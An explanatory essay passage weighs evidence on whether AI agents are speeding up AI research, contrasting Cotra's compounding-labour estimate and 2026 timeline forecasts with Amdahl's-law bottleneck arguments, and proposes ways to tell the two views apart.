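With computing power unchanged, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic staff informally report. The agreement is weak support for the estimate, because people's impressions of their own speed are unreliable and the calculation depends on the assumed formula.

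If better models speed up the work on their successors, progress could compound, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough during 2027 that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI having so large an effect by November 2026 was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change, so the uncertainty in that assessment also applies to their forecast.

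METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz shares that view but points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this finding largely on trust.

### The slowest step

Kapoor and Narayanan expect the parts of research that agents do badly to limit the whole. By Amdahl's law, if agents make 80% of the work 100 times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before:

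overall speedup = 1 / (0.20 + 0.80/100) = 1 / 0.208 ≈ 4.8

Making the 80% instantaneous would raise this only to 5. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own data, saying that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and that computing power may become a greater constraint.

Choosing what to study may be the slowest step. In the shadow evaluations, agents did all the engineering but abandoned promising ideas too early. METR found a related weakness in newer tests of public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new evaluations for AI. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

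The two sides differ mainly over whether more of one input can replace another. In Cotra's formula, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the output with no extra computing power, and output can keep growing without limit as labour is added. Amdahl's law caps the total speedup because nothing can replace the slow steps. Under that law, reaching Cotra's tenfold figure for researchers' own work would be demanding, since agents would have to speed up at least 90% of it. But the law assumes a fixed list of tasks, and researchers can change the list, for example by running many cheap experiments instead of deliberating over which one to run.

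Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between the two. The growth of computing power has not accelerated, so a doubling from extra labour counts against the strongest bottleneck views, according to which labour alone should hardly help, but does not rule out a shortage of computing power later. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's role needs another explanation for the faster progress, such as that reinforcement learning made improvements easier to find.

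### What would tell the two views apart

A doubling of the pace of development is compatible with both the bottleneck view and the compounding view. Under Amdahl's law, agents could double the pace by greatly speeding up half of the work, but the pace would then level off however good they became at that half. To triple it, they would have to speed up at least two thirds of the work. It would be evidence against the bottleneck view if progress kept accelerating while agents' share of the work stayed the same, and against the compounding view if the pace leveled off even as agents became much faster.

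Companies could also test the constraints directly by giving some teams more agent use but no extra computing power, giving others the reverse, and comparing which teams produce improvements that still work in a full training run. Security restrictions at OpenAI in August 2026 came close to such an experiment. They cut the GPUs allotted to work on its Astra models by 59% in a week, and researchers moved other work onto most of the freed capacity. That suggests computing power was scarce, but OpenAI reported only where the GPUs went and not how the pace of research changed.

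Records of how researchers spend their time would also help. If a growing share goes to waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next, those steps are becoming the bottleneck. Benchmarks with clear answers can miss this, so the most informative results would come from work like designing evaluations, where METR's staff have so far found nothing they could use.
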